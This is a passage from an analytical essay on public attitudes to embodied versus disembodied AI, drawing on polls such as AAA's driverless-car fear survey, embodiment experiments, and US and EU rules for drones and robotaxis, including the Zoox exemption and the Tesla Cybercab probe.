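AAA, the American motoring association, has surveyed drivers about self-driving cars every year since 2016, according to its regional club AAA Oregon/Idaho. In the first survey, three in four drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports that 81% of women and 67% of men were afraid.

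In AAA's surveys, the share of American drivers afraid of driverless vehicles fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% by December. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The share rose to 73% in AAA's next survey, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018) links the rise to that crash and other publicised incidents.

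Fear rose ten points within months of a widely reported death, as Kuran and Sunstein's availability theory predicts. But it had been even higher in early 2017, before the crash. The crash may have interrupted a decline, but it can't explain why most drivers were already afraid. A single rise is also not enough to separate the effect of the crash from that of anything else that happened that spring.

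*Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*, an article on the car-sales site Cars.com, reports that 71% of respondents were still afraid of self-driving cars in 2019. AAA recorded another spike in fear in 2023, and fear had not fallen by 2024, when 66% were afraid and 25% were unsure, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists*. In the 2025 survey of 888 people, which InsideEVs covered, 61% were afraid, 26% were unsure and 13% would trust the car. A sample that small has a margin of error of at least three points, so the five-point drop since 2024 may partly be chance.

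Fear fell by about 14 points over nine years, with large swings. During that time, companies went from testing cars with a safety driver to selling rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. If greater capability made people more afraid, fear should have risen.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, AAA's research charity, runs a separate annual survey. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with riding in robotaxis and fully automated private cars fell over those years, whereas AAA's own yearly poll shows fear falling from 71% to 61%. The foundation counted only licensed drivers who knew at least a little about vehicle automation, which could explain some of the disagreement. People can also stop being afraid without becoming comfortable, especially when a poll lets them say they are unsure.

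The foundation found that comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose while comfort with automated cars fell. A train is much heavier than a car and can kill far more people in one accident, but it runs on its own track, and passengers have never steered one. Those differences could matter more to people than size or physical presence does. Slovic's idea of dread allows for this, since it includes whether people feel a hazard is controllable.

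Attitudes to the car itself lead to a similar conclusion. In a survey reported by Fortune (2017), 78% of drivers were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, but 59% wanted self-driving features in their next car. The foundation found that between 2019 and 2025 drivers moved towards preferring "Level 2" systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. A Level 2 car and a fully automated one can have the same body and hit a pedestrian equally hard. They differ in whether a person remains in charge, which is a difference in capability.

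These results fit better with a fear of machines that act alone than with a fear of large moving machines in themselves. A body may strengthen that fear because the passenger is inside when something goes wrong. If people do fear machines that act alone, an AI agent that could empty a bank account without asking should cause some of the same unease.

### People have used chatbots and imagined robots

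Pew found that 49% of US adults say they use AI chatbots, while only 5% had ridden in a driverless car. In a larger US survey of 8,567 people in February and March 2026, 7% had ridden in one, although 81% knew that companies offer such rides (TBD National Center, a transport research centre at the University of Texas). Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo runs a robotaxi service, only 5% of 1,280 residents had recently used one, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

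So when a poll compares the two, it mostly compares opinions of something people have used with opinions of something they have read about or seen in a film. Bishop found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Part of that gap must come from selection, since frightened people are less likely to order a robotaxi. To measure the effect of the ride itself, researchers would need to question the same people before and after their first trip, and ideally choose at random who gets one.

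Experience with AI also doesn't always seem to reduce worry about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that Americans under 30 use AI more than older Americans do, but are more likely to expect it to harm society and them personally.

JD Power (2026), which sells market research to the car industry, surveyed 2,898 American vehicle owners in April. Its index of confidence in self-driving vehicles stayed at 39 out of 100, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Trust of Autonomous Cars Not Automatic* (2026), although more people than before could correctly identify what full automation means. The index combines seven attributes, including whether people intend to buy such a vehicle, so it measures more than fear.

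Mental health chatbots are a fairer comparison with care robots than ChatGPT is. Only 7% of the UK public had used one, so most people who were concerned about them were also judging something they had to imagine. The chatbots caused more concern than the care robots.

### How much the wording changes

Polls about the same American robotaxis and driverless cars give noticeably different results depending on the question:

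- **Afraid.** In AAA's 2025 survey 61% were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In the same survey, 53% said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.
- **Uncomfortable.** Pew's figure of 71% combines "not too" and "not at all" comfortable.
- **Unlikely to try.** Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) found that 56% were not very likely or not likely at all to try a service such as Waymo if it was available to them.
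- **Never comfortable.** In August 2025 YouGov found that 53% would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. When cost and convenience were equal, 78% preferred a human driver.

These figures range from 53% to 71%, even without the question about preferring a human driver, although the polls took place within about a year of one another. That 18-point spread is larger than the 12-point gap between driverless cars and mental health chatbots in the British survey. Comparing one pollster's driverless-car figure with another's chatbot figure could therefore produce a large difference in fear that comes only from the wording.

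GWI's *Autonomous vehicles* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells consumer data, compares opinions of self-driving cars with the finding that 26% of people who know about AI agents are comfortable with an agent taking an action on their behalf. That figure is low for software without a body, and it fits the idea that people dislike giving up control. But "an action" could mean anything from booking a table to selling shares, and the company was writing partly to promote its own data. The result is worth following up with a question that names specific actions.

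Attitudes also differ by country. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, from November 2026, found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. The British survey comparing machines with software may therefore overstate how much driverless cars stand out in other countries.

### Fear of riding and support for rules

AAA's headline question is about fear of driverless cars, so even a perfect series of answers would be little evidence of demand for rules. Someone who is afraid to ride in a driverless car can avoid it without wanting the government to regulate it, just as many people would never skydive but have no wish to ban it. A regular robotaxi passenger, on the other hand, may want every crash reported.

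Fox 4's *Poll* (2026) reports that 36% of people in Austin, Texas, considered autonomous vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Yet between 80% and 83% in the three cities supported making companies report all collisions to government agencies. If fear were the main reason for wanting crash reports, support should have differed more between the cities. An interest group, Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States, ran the poll, and people rarely object to a reporting duty that places no burden on them, so the figures are better evidence of the differences between cities than of the true level of support.

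Support is lower for stricter measures such as bans. *As Tesla and Google's Waymo move forward with autonomous driving* (Molla, 2025) describes an August 2025 poll by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report. About 70% of Americans said they would not ride in a robotaxi, and about half, still a large share for a ban, thought that Tesla's "full self-driving" system should be illegal. The two figures are hard to compare because the questions concern different products and Tesla's name may have affected the answers.

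The British researchers asked about regulation only for AI as a whole, so their results don't show whether people wanted stricter rules for driverless cars than for chatbots. 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Large majorities also wanted the government or regulators to have specific powers, and 88% thought it important that they could stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

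Older European surveys had questions specifically about robots. In the European Commission's 2012 Eurobarometer survey, 70% of people in the EU had a positive view of robots, but 60% wanted to ban them from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people. By 2017 Eurobarometer's questions covered "robots and artificial intelligence" together, and 88% of respondents agreed that these technologies require careful management. We can't tell from those answers which of the two people had in mind. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe addressed this problem in an American survey by randomly varying the wording.

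Majorities also support banning some kinds of software. The AIMS survey of US adults, which the Sentience Institute, an American research group, ran in 2021 and 2023, found in 2023 that 63% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans and 69% supported banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings. The questions define these systems by their mental abilities and don't require a body, though respondents may still have pictured robots. Respondents also give up nothing by supporting a ban on something that doesn't exist yet. Asking about a ban on chatbots, which half of American adults already use, would be a harder test of support for banning software.

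## Experiments that vary whether an AI has a body

A poll that compares attitudes to driverless cars and chatbots can't isolate the effect of having a body, because the two also differ in purpose and in how familiar they are. Experiments can remove some of those differences. If researchers randomly assign people to read about either a robot or a program, the two groups should be alike on average. Any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance then comes from what they read.

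### One word changed in a survey question

The experiment closest to the question is in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for which YouGov surveyed 2,000 US adults in June 2018. Each person read one of three statements, chosen at random, and said how much they agreed with it. The statements were that AI requires careful management, that robots do, and that AI and robots do.

The wording made little difference. The published averages fit a scale from −2 (totally disagree) to 2 (totally agree), on which the group that read about AI averaged 1.49. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, which holds the survey's statistical results, the group that read about robots scored 0.09 points lower (standard error 0.05), and the group that read about both scored 0.03 points lower. A test of all three groups together gave F = 1.92 and p = 0.146, meaning that if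 the wording had no effect, chance would still produce differences at least this large about 15% of the time.

The standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to 0.01 points for the effect of the robots wording. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, or with people being slightly less insistent about managing robots than about managing AI. They are hard to reconcile with the word "robots" making people much more insistent. A null result can also come from a study that is too small, but this one had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.14 points in either direction.

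However, the question left little room for answers to differ. Across the three versions, 82% agreed, 6% disagreed and most of the rest said they didn't know. About half totally agreed, and someone who totally agrees that AI needs careful management can't agree more strongly about robots. A person could also agree with the statement and oppose every law on the subject, because a company's own quality control would count as careful management.

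Many people in the AI group were probably picturing machines anyway, which would have reduced the difference between the groups. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that, in another part of the survey, 64% of people thought social robots used AI, 56% thought driverless cars did and 54% thought autonomous drones did, while majorities thought Google Search and Netflix recommendations did not.

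The experiment took place more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Americans are now more likely to think of a chatbot when they hear "AI", so repeating the experiment would better compare machines with software and might give a different result.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked about 13 problems that AI might cause. Respondents estimated how likely each was to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years, and rated how important it was for governments and technology companies to manage it carefully. The table shows seven of the 13, ordered by likelihood multiplied by importance.

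| Problem | Importance | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 2.56 | 69% | 1.77 |
| Data privacy | 2.62 | 67% | 1.75 |
| Fake and harmful content online | 2.53 | 69% | 1.74 |
| Cyberattacks | 2.59 | 66% | 1.71 |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles | 2.56 | 62% | 1.58 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2.58 | 55% | 1.42 |
| Failure of a critical AI system | 2.47 | 55% | 1.36 |

The top four are mainly software problems. Autonomous vehicles came fifth when the question was about the United States and 11th when it was about the whole world. But the importance ratings are so close together that the ranking depends mostly on likelihood. On importance alone, autonomous weapons came third and autonomous vehicles tied for fourth. So Americans in 2018 thought data and online problems were more likely to affect many people, but did not consider autonomous vehicles and weapons less important.

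### Robots, AI programs and computers

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020), Lima, Kim and colleagues ran a similar wording test on a legal question. They asked 1,270 Americans, recruited online, whether future machines should have any of 11 rights, such as owning assets, suing people or being protected from cruelty. Half of the experimental conditions referred to "robots" and half to "AI programs".

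Participants opposed ten of the 11 rights, and which term they read made no detectable difference, either before (p = 0.231) or after (p = 0.678) they read some background on legal personhood. Describing the machine as fully autonomous made them slightly more favourable, by about 0.1 standard deviations before the background reading and 0.17 after it. The experiment is a second case in which the word "robot" had no visible effect on a legal opinion. It isn't direct evidence about regulation, though, because giving a machine rights is very different from restricting the company that makes it.

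A 2020 wording experiment suggests the opposite. For *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon collected words that 705 people associated with AI, then tested how such words affected the anxiety of another 552 people. Participants viewed "computers" more positively than "robots".

Participants viewed "computers" more positively than both "robots" and "new technologies". This fits a preference for familiar things at least as well as the idea that bodies cause fear. Robots and new technologies are both unfamiliar, but the phrase "new technologies" doesn't suggest a body. Computers are also physical objects, and most people have one at home. The abstract doesn't give the size of the difference, and anxiety is less directly related to regulation than Zhang and Dafoe's question about management.

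### Robots in the room

Changing a word is a weak way to give an AI a body, and robotics researchers have often gone further by putting people in front of a real machine. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of embodiment published from 2003 to 2017. Many researchers want to know whether a physical robot is worth its cost when a cheaper character on a screen could do the same job. Earlier work suggested that people find the physical robot more engaging and enjoyable.

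Those findings are evidence against a general fear of machines with bodies. But Deng and colleagues covered only social robots, such as tutors and companions, which don't need to move or lift anything to do their jobs. Regulators are more concerned about machines that drive, fly or carry heavy loads. Someone who enjoys talking to a small robot tutor may still want strict rules for a self-driving delivery truck.

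In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested advice with much higher stakes, using a simulated drone war with 135 participants. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of the images and decide whether to fire a missile at that place. A humanoid robot gave its opinion before the final decision. The robot was in the room for 66 participants and appeared as a life-sized projection for the other 69. Participants didn't know that it disagreed with them at random half of the time.

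When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The robot's physical presence had no detectable effect on how much its advice changed their identifications (p = 0.860) or their decisions to fire (p = 0.996). People rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent and lifelike than the projected one, but their safety ratings did not differ significantly.

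These estimates are imprecise. For the identifications, the confidence interval is consistent with a body more than tripling the effect of the robot's disagreement, measured in odds, or cutting it to about a quarter. The projected robot also had a face, a voice and gestures, and Holbrook and colleagues suspect that these human-like features were strong enough to hide any effect of physical presence. Comparing the robot with plain text on a screen would have been a better test of what a body adds.

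*Social Robotics for Disabled Students* (Markelius, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) made almost that comparison by running the same software, partly based on GPT-4, in Pepper, a 120 cm humanoid robot, and in an Amazon Echo Dot, a small speaker. Each of 31 disabled students at Cambridge University used both devices to find information about lecture recordings and to talk through a personal problem.

The students found the robot more disturbing, by 1.21 points on a five-point scale in the main estimate. This score averages ratings of how weird, creepy, uncanny and scary it seemed. They also rated the robot 2.25 points higher for sociability and about one point higher for understanding their disability. The body made the same software seem both creepier and more likeable, so measuring only one of these reactions would give a misleading idea of how people felt about the robot.

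The estimated difference of 1.21 points applies to a student with none of the listed disabilities, because the statistical model adjusts separately for each type, but every participant had at least one. For autistic students, the estimated difference was only 0.56 points. For students with mobility difficulties, it was reversed, with the speaker about one point more disturbing, but there were only two such students. The devices also had different voices, which may explain some of the difference in sociability. One student found the speaker's voice jarring and monotonous.

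The students, only five of whom had used a social robot before, answered questions about robots at the start and end of the session. Afterwards they were more apprehensive about using robots to support disabled students (p = 0.012) and thought a robot would be less useful to them personally (p = 0.034). This is evidence that people's unease about robots doesn't fade as soon as they meet one, though the session lasted only an hour.

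### Protecting the robot

People can also be more protective of a machine that has a body. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between descriptions whose features vary randomly and independently, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature. The 1,163 American participants each saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose which one in each pair it would be more morally wrong to harm.

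Compared with having no physical body, a robot-like body made people 6.6 percentage points more likely to choose a being, and a human-like body made them 15.9 points more likely. Acting on moral judgements to a great extent added 23.7 points and expressing emotions to a great extent added 22.1, both more than either body. Acting autonomously to a great extent added 10.6 points, more than the robot-like body but less than the human-like one.

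The body has a clear effect here, in a large sample. But the effect concerns harm to the machine, so it could more easily lead to laws against abusing robots than to laws that protect people from them. The gap between the two kinds of body suggests that much of the effect comes from looking human, yet drones and driverless cars, which don't look human, were among the first automated systems that governments regulated.

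In the first of six studies in *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025), 204 participants saw a photograph of a person. Some were told that it showed a human being, and others that it showed an advanced robot. Those told it was a robot were less comfortable with the idea of interacting with it, even though the pictures were of the same people. Believing it was a robot was enough to cause discomfort without any change in its appearance.

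### Blame for the same decision

If people blame a machine with a body more than a program that makes the same choice, this could help explain stricter liability rules for robots. Malle and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *AI in the Sky* (2019). In three surveys, participants read about an AI agent, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot deciding whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound when a child might die. The comparison is useful because the missile is equally dangerous in each version.

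The decision and its possible victims are the same for the AI agent and the drone, so any difference in blame would have to come from how people see the two machines. But blaming the drone more would not show that people want a new rule for drones.

People's general dislike of machine decisions doesn't seem to depend on whether the machine has a body. *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) found across nine studies that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. The aversion appeared both for machines that drive, which have bodies, and for machines that make legal decisions, which usually don't. It was related to the belief that machines can't fully think or feel, and it persisted when the decisions turned out well.

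*Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on blaming and punishing AI, cites work in which people made different moral judgements of robots and disembodied AI. But when studies compared humans with machines, people typically blamed the human more for the same act. If that holds on the road, a human driver would get more blame than an automated car for the same crash, so blame would be a poor explanation for why driverless cars need permits that human drivers don't.

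The review also shows how difficult it is to measure blame for a car. Waytz and colleagues asked whether, after an accident involving an autonomous vehicle, the engineer should be punished, the company should be punished financially, and the car should be destroyed. Ungless and colleagues think that destroying a car feels more like punishment than deleting a copy of a program does, so a body may give people something to punish. They present this as an intuition that still needs an experiment, and their review does not cover demand for regulation.

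### Experiments that ask about rules

Most of this research measures liking, trust or blame. Very little measures support for regulation, which doesn't follow directly from any of them. The Cambridge students, for example, found the robot both creepier and friendlier, but were not asked whether it should need a licence.

An experiment by Złotowski and colleagues (2017) held the body constant and had an outcome closer to policy. De Freitas and colleagues cite it as showing that reactions to robots included less support for robotics research. According to Ladak and colleagues, people had more negative attitudes towards autonomous robots than towards non-autonomous ones, partly because they saw a threat to jobs and to human uniqueness. All of the machines were robots, so this difference comes from what they could do without a person, which fits the capability explanation better than the salience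 explanation.

The largest recent experiment on rules for AI is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

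People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Lundgren and Tallberg found this preference about equally strong in all three areas. We might expect it to be stronger in warfare than in the workplace if the thought of killer robots made people want much more caution. Warfare did, however, increase support for international rules. It also increased support for government control compared with the workplace, where people had no clear preference between governments and companies.

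The experiment provides only indirect evidence about embodiment, because military AI includes software that picks targets and workplace AI includes robots. It also measured what people wanted rules to achieve, not how strict they wanted them to be. Someone could prefer safety to innovation in both areas but want a ban on autonomous weapons and only a disclosure rule for hiring software.

Respondents who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety. This is consistent with the claim that fear leads to demand for rules, but fear wasn't randomly assigned. People who generally favour caution might both see more risk and choose safer rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has the same limitation. It uses answers from 1,099 Americans in the 2023 AIMS survey to study how trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced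 kinds. The survey used several terms, including "robots/AIs" and "chatbots", but randomly assigning them to respondents could have directly tested whether robots attract more support for bans.

### A better experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg's method would work well for this question if researchers changed it to randomly vary the features of AI systems. Each participant would read about several systems and choose a rule for each one.

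| Feature | Possible versions | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Body | None; a knee-high wheeled robot; an adult-sized humanoid | Whether a visible machine attracts stricter rules when everything else is the same |
| Typical harm | Lost savings; a broken leg; a death | The bodily-harm explanation |
| Expected victims per year | 1; 20; 200 | Whether people respond to the size of a risk |
| Independence | A person approves each action; the system acts alone | Part of the capability explanation |
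| Existing regulator | An agency already covers similar products; none does | Whether people prefer to extend old rules |

For a fair comparison, the software has to be able to cause the same injuries as the robots. For example, an experiment could describe a medical AI as either a program that could recommend a fatal dose of insulin or a robot that could inject one.

The possible answers should range from no rule to a ban, with liability, disclosure, incident reporting and approval in between. Each should have a stated drawback, such as a higher price or a year's delay before patients can use the system. Otherwise most people might choose strict rules for everything, and the experiment would have the same ceiling effect as Zhang and Dafoe's.

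If participants chose stricter rules for the humanoid than for the program when both injured the same number of people equally badly, that would support the salience explanation. If the difference disappeared once participants knew the harms were equal, bodily harm would be the better explanation. Researchers would also have to ask how many injuries participants expected, because some might not believe that a program could hurt as many patients as a robot and would be responding to that perceived difference in risk.

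Pictures could make the body more vivid than a line of text. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes a platform that uses AI to create images for this kind of experiment. In a trial with designs for care robots, the robot's size accounted for 41.0% of the total importance of features in people's choices, its way of moving for 28.5%, and its general style for 15.2%. This suggests that studies should vary size and movement separately, since a single "robot" condition could hide large differences. The trial asked people which robot they preferred, so it doesn't show that size frightened them.

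A sample of ordinary size would be enough. Researchers need about 1,570 judgements of each kind of body, or roughly 4,700 for three kinds, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in support for requiring approval when support is around 50%. A thousand people who each judged eight systems would provide 8,000 judgements, which leaves some allowance for the similarity between one person's answers.

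Even a clear result would show only what the public wants. Giving the same descriptions to legislators and agency staff would test the people who write the rules, but a questionnaire can't recreate the pressure they face after a fatal crash or during a lobbying campaign.

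## What triggers the rules for drones, driverless vehicles and robots

Statutes and regulations, unlike surveys, show what governments did. The most informative part is usually the definition of which machines a rule covers. Some definitions refer to the body, such as a robot's legs or a car's brake pedal. Others refer to a hazard, such as how hard a falling drone would hit someone, or to a capability, such as driving with nobody watching the road. A weight limit can look like a rule about bodies when officials chose it as a measure of hazard, so their reasons for choosing the limit matter too.

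### Drones on either side of 250 grams

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates drones in the United States. People who fly for fun have to register if their drone weighs more than 0.55 pounds, or about 250 grams. A drone that needs registration also needs Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts its identity, location and altitude. (Perlo and colleagues describe Remote ID as compulsory for all drones, but the lightest recreational ones are exempt.)

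Paid work and other non-recreational flights usually fall under Part 107, a set of rules from 2016 for drones under 55 pounds. The pilot must pass a written test, keep the drone in sight and normally stay below 400 feet. Drones flown under Part 107 need registration and Remote ID whatever they weigh.

The 250-gram line comes from a calculation. In 2015 the FAA convened a task force that included manufacturers, retailers and pilots' groups, and it estimated how often a falling drone would kill someone on the ground:

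1. A 250-gram drone falls at about 25 metres per second, so it lands with ½ × 0.25 × 25² ≈ 78 joules of energy.
2. An object with about 80 joules has roughly a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head.
3. The task force assumed one failure per 100 flight hours over a city with 10,000 people per square mile, or 0.00386 per square metre. It assumed that one person in five was outdoors and unprotected, and that each was a target of 0.02 square metres, about the size of a head seen from above.
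4. Multiplying these figures gives 0.01 × 0.00386 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.3 ≈ 4.6 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per flight hour, or about one death in 20 million hours.

The task force thought this risk low enough to leave lighter drones unregistered. A drone with a better autopilot would presumably crash less often, but the calculation used the same failure rate for every drone.

Suppose, then, that a company sells two drones with the same autopilot, one weighing 249 grams and the other 251.

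| | 249 grams | 251 grams |
|---|---|---|
| Energy at 25 metres per second | 77.8 joules | 78.4 joules |
| US, flown for fun | No registration or Remote ID | Registration and Remote ID |
| US, flown for paid work | Pilot's test, registration and Remote ID | The same |
| EU, with a camera | Operator registers | Operator registers |
| EU, without a camera | No registration | Operator registers |

The two drones have the same capability and almost the same energy, so the rules change sharply between them because regulators have to set a threshold somewhere. Britain moved part of its own threshold in 2026, when it began requiring a basic theory test for people flying drones of 100 grams or more. The EU's camera rule covers light drones, except toys, because they can record people, not because they can injure them.

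American law on very light drones supports both the bodily-harm and the inherited-law explanations. The weight exemption for recreational flyers fits the bodily-harm explanation. But someone paid to fly a 249-gram drone needs a certificate, mainly because aviation law has long treated commercial flying more strictly than flying for pleasure.

Inherited law also blocked registration of recreational drones for a time. In 2012 Congress had barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft, which hobbyists had flown for decades with little supervision. A federal appeals court therefore struck down registration for recreational drones in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December. Inheritance can't be the whole explanation, because hobbyists' drones would then have kept the lenient treatment of model aircraft.

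Part 107's rules for flying drones over people depend more directly on hazard. The lightest category covers drones of up to 0.55 pounds without exposed blades that could cut skin. For heavier drones, the next two categories limit the energy transferred in a collision to 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) and 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules). A foam drone could therefore qualify even if a rigid drone of the same weight did not.

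### When a drone flies out of sight

Capability plays a larger part when a drone flies beyond its operator's sight. Part 107 relies on the pilot's eyesight to prevent collisions, and a pilot who wants to fly beyond that range normally needs a waiver. The proposed Part 108 would replace case-by-case waivers with a general system for these flights. Drones would depend more on equipment to avoid other aircraft, and the company running the flights would bear more responsibility than an individual pilot. The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds and sets stricter conditions for flights over more densely populated areas.

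The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a White House office had been reviewing the final version since 10 July and had not finished by 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline. The main dispute is over right of way. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance.

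Part 108 would make approval depend on a new capability, but its purpose is to allow more drone flights. A June 2025 executive order also aimed to make such flights easier. Fear of drones does not easily explain these measures, especially since Part 108 would require some human pilots to give way to drones.

The EU sorts drone operations into three categories. The *open* category covers lower-risk flights, which need no prior authorisation but must stay within limits on the drone's weight and its distance from people. The *specific* category usually requires an authorisation or a declaration, and the *certified* category covers the most dangerous flights, such as those carrying passengers. As Perlo and colleagues explain, EU rules distinguish an automatic drone, which follows a planned route, from an autonomous one, which finds its own way without a pilot intervening. Autonomous drones can't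 fly in the open category. Two 249-gram drones could therefore face different rules in Europe because of their software, while an American hobbyist could fly both without registering them.

The EU system is less strict in practice than it may sound. Perlo and colleagues note that national authorities often rely on pilots' own declarations that their flights pose little danger to people nearby.

### The missing brake pedal

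American carmakers don't need federal approval before selling a new model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet them, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. NHTSA can investigate afterwards. The standards cover things such as brakes, mirrors and crash protection. They don't include a driving test, because the states license human drivers.

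A company can therefore fit self-driving equipment to an ordinary car, leave the steering wheel in place and carry passengers with nobody behind it, without special federal approval. Amazon's Zoox built a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, and Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* identifies the missing controls as the reason it needed federal permission. Waymo's current fleet keeps its controls, and the quality of the driving didn't determine which of the two companies had to apply.

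Zoox first certified for itself that the vehicle met the standards. It later told NHTSA that it had done so in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards, but recognised that the agency considered pedals, wipers and mirrors compulsory. In 2025 NHTSA gave the company an exemption for demonstrations. Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that the vehicles complied with the standards, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

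Before 2025, NHTSA's demonstration programme was open only to imported vehicles. Between 2016 and 2024, the agency used it to exempt 347 vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states. A foreign-built shuttle could get an exemption that an American-built one with identical software could not. That difference came from the wording of an older programme, not from fear or hazard.

Zoox needed another exemption to charge for rides. It applied in August 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards, according to the Federal Register notice *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). The company argued that complying would stop it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The brake standard, for example, requires a pedal, but the vehicle has no driver to press it.

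NHTSA (2026) accepted that argument and granted the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) lists several conditions:

- Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road.
- Its remote operators must be in the United States.
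- It must publish maps of where the vehicles run.
- It can't sell the vehicles to the public.

NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can expand as Zoox's driving system matures. It can withdraw the exemption if serious safety problems appear. Capability matters here only because the missing pedal gave NHTSA a reason to set conditions. A Waymo car that drove worse than a Zoox would not need an exemption as long as it had pedals.

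### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla took a different approach with a similar vehicle, the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It told NHTSA that the Cybercabs met all applicable standards, then began commercial service with a few of them in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, according to its notice *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

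The dispute is over whether the federal rules on manual controls are "applicable" to the Cybercab. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports Tesla's view that they are not. If NHTSA agreed, Tesla could build any number of Cybercabs, while Zoox would still be limited to 2,500 vehicles a year because it asked for permission. If NHTSA disagreed, Tesla would need an exemption or a change in the standards. The investigation concerns how Tesla certified the car, so NHTSA could decide whether the Cybercab stays on the road without assessing how well it drives.

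### Loosening the federal rules

Meanwhile, NHTSA is removing many of the requirements that assume a human driver. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a law firm's review, describes proposals to exempt vehicles without manual controls from the rules on visible gear positions and on wiping and defrosting the windscreen. Another proposal concerns the tyre pressure label, which must go on the "driver's side", which such vehicles don't have.

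The most instructive example is the proposed change to the brake standard, which would no longer require driverless vehicles to have a hand or foot control but would still require them to stop within the same distance as other cars. NHTSA left aside whether a vehicle brakes at the right moment, which it called "an independent question" about the driving system. A robotaxi with good brakes could therefore meet the standard even if its software failed to notice a pedestrian.

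In June 2026 NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary programme from the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required participating companies to share information about how they developed and ran their vehicles. Perlo and colleagues had called it a promising model for other robots. According to Covington, companies told NHTSA that few would take part, while safety groups thought a voluntary programme was too weak.

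The policy also includes plans for stricter rules. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million project to help create the first national performance standards for automated vehicles. The agency's head expects to have developed the first such standards by the end of the Trump administration. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the planned requirements would govern how the vehicles behave on the road.

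If NHTSA completes both parts, driving ability will replace pedals and mirrors as the main federal concern. But the agency could finish removing the old requirements years before it has a driving standard. Companies would then no longer go through the exemption process that NHTSA now uses to attach conditions to vehicles such as Zoox's. The agency would still have its general power to investigate defects and require recalls.

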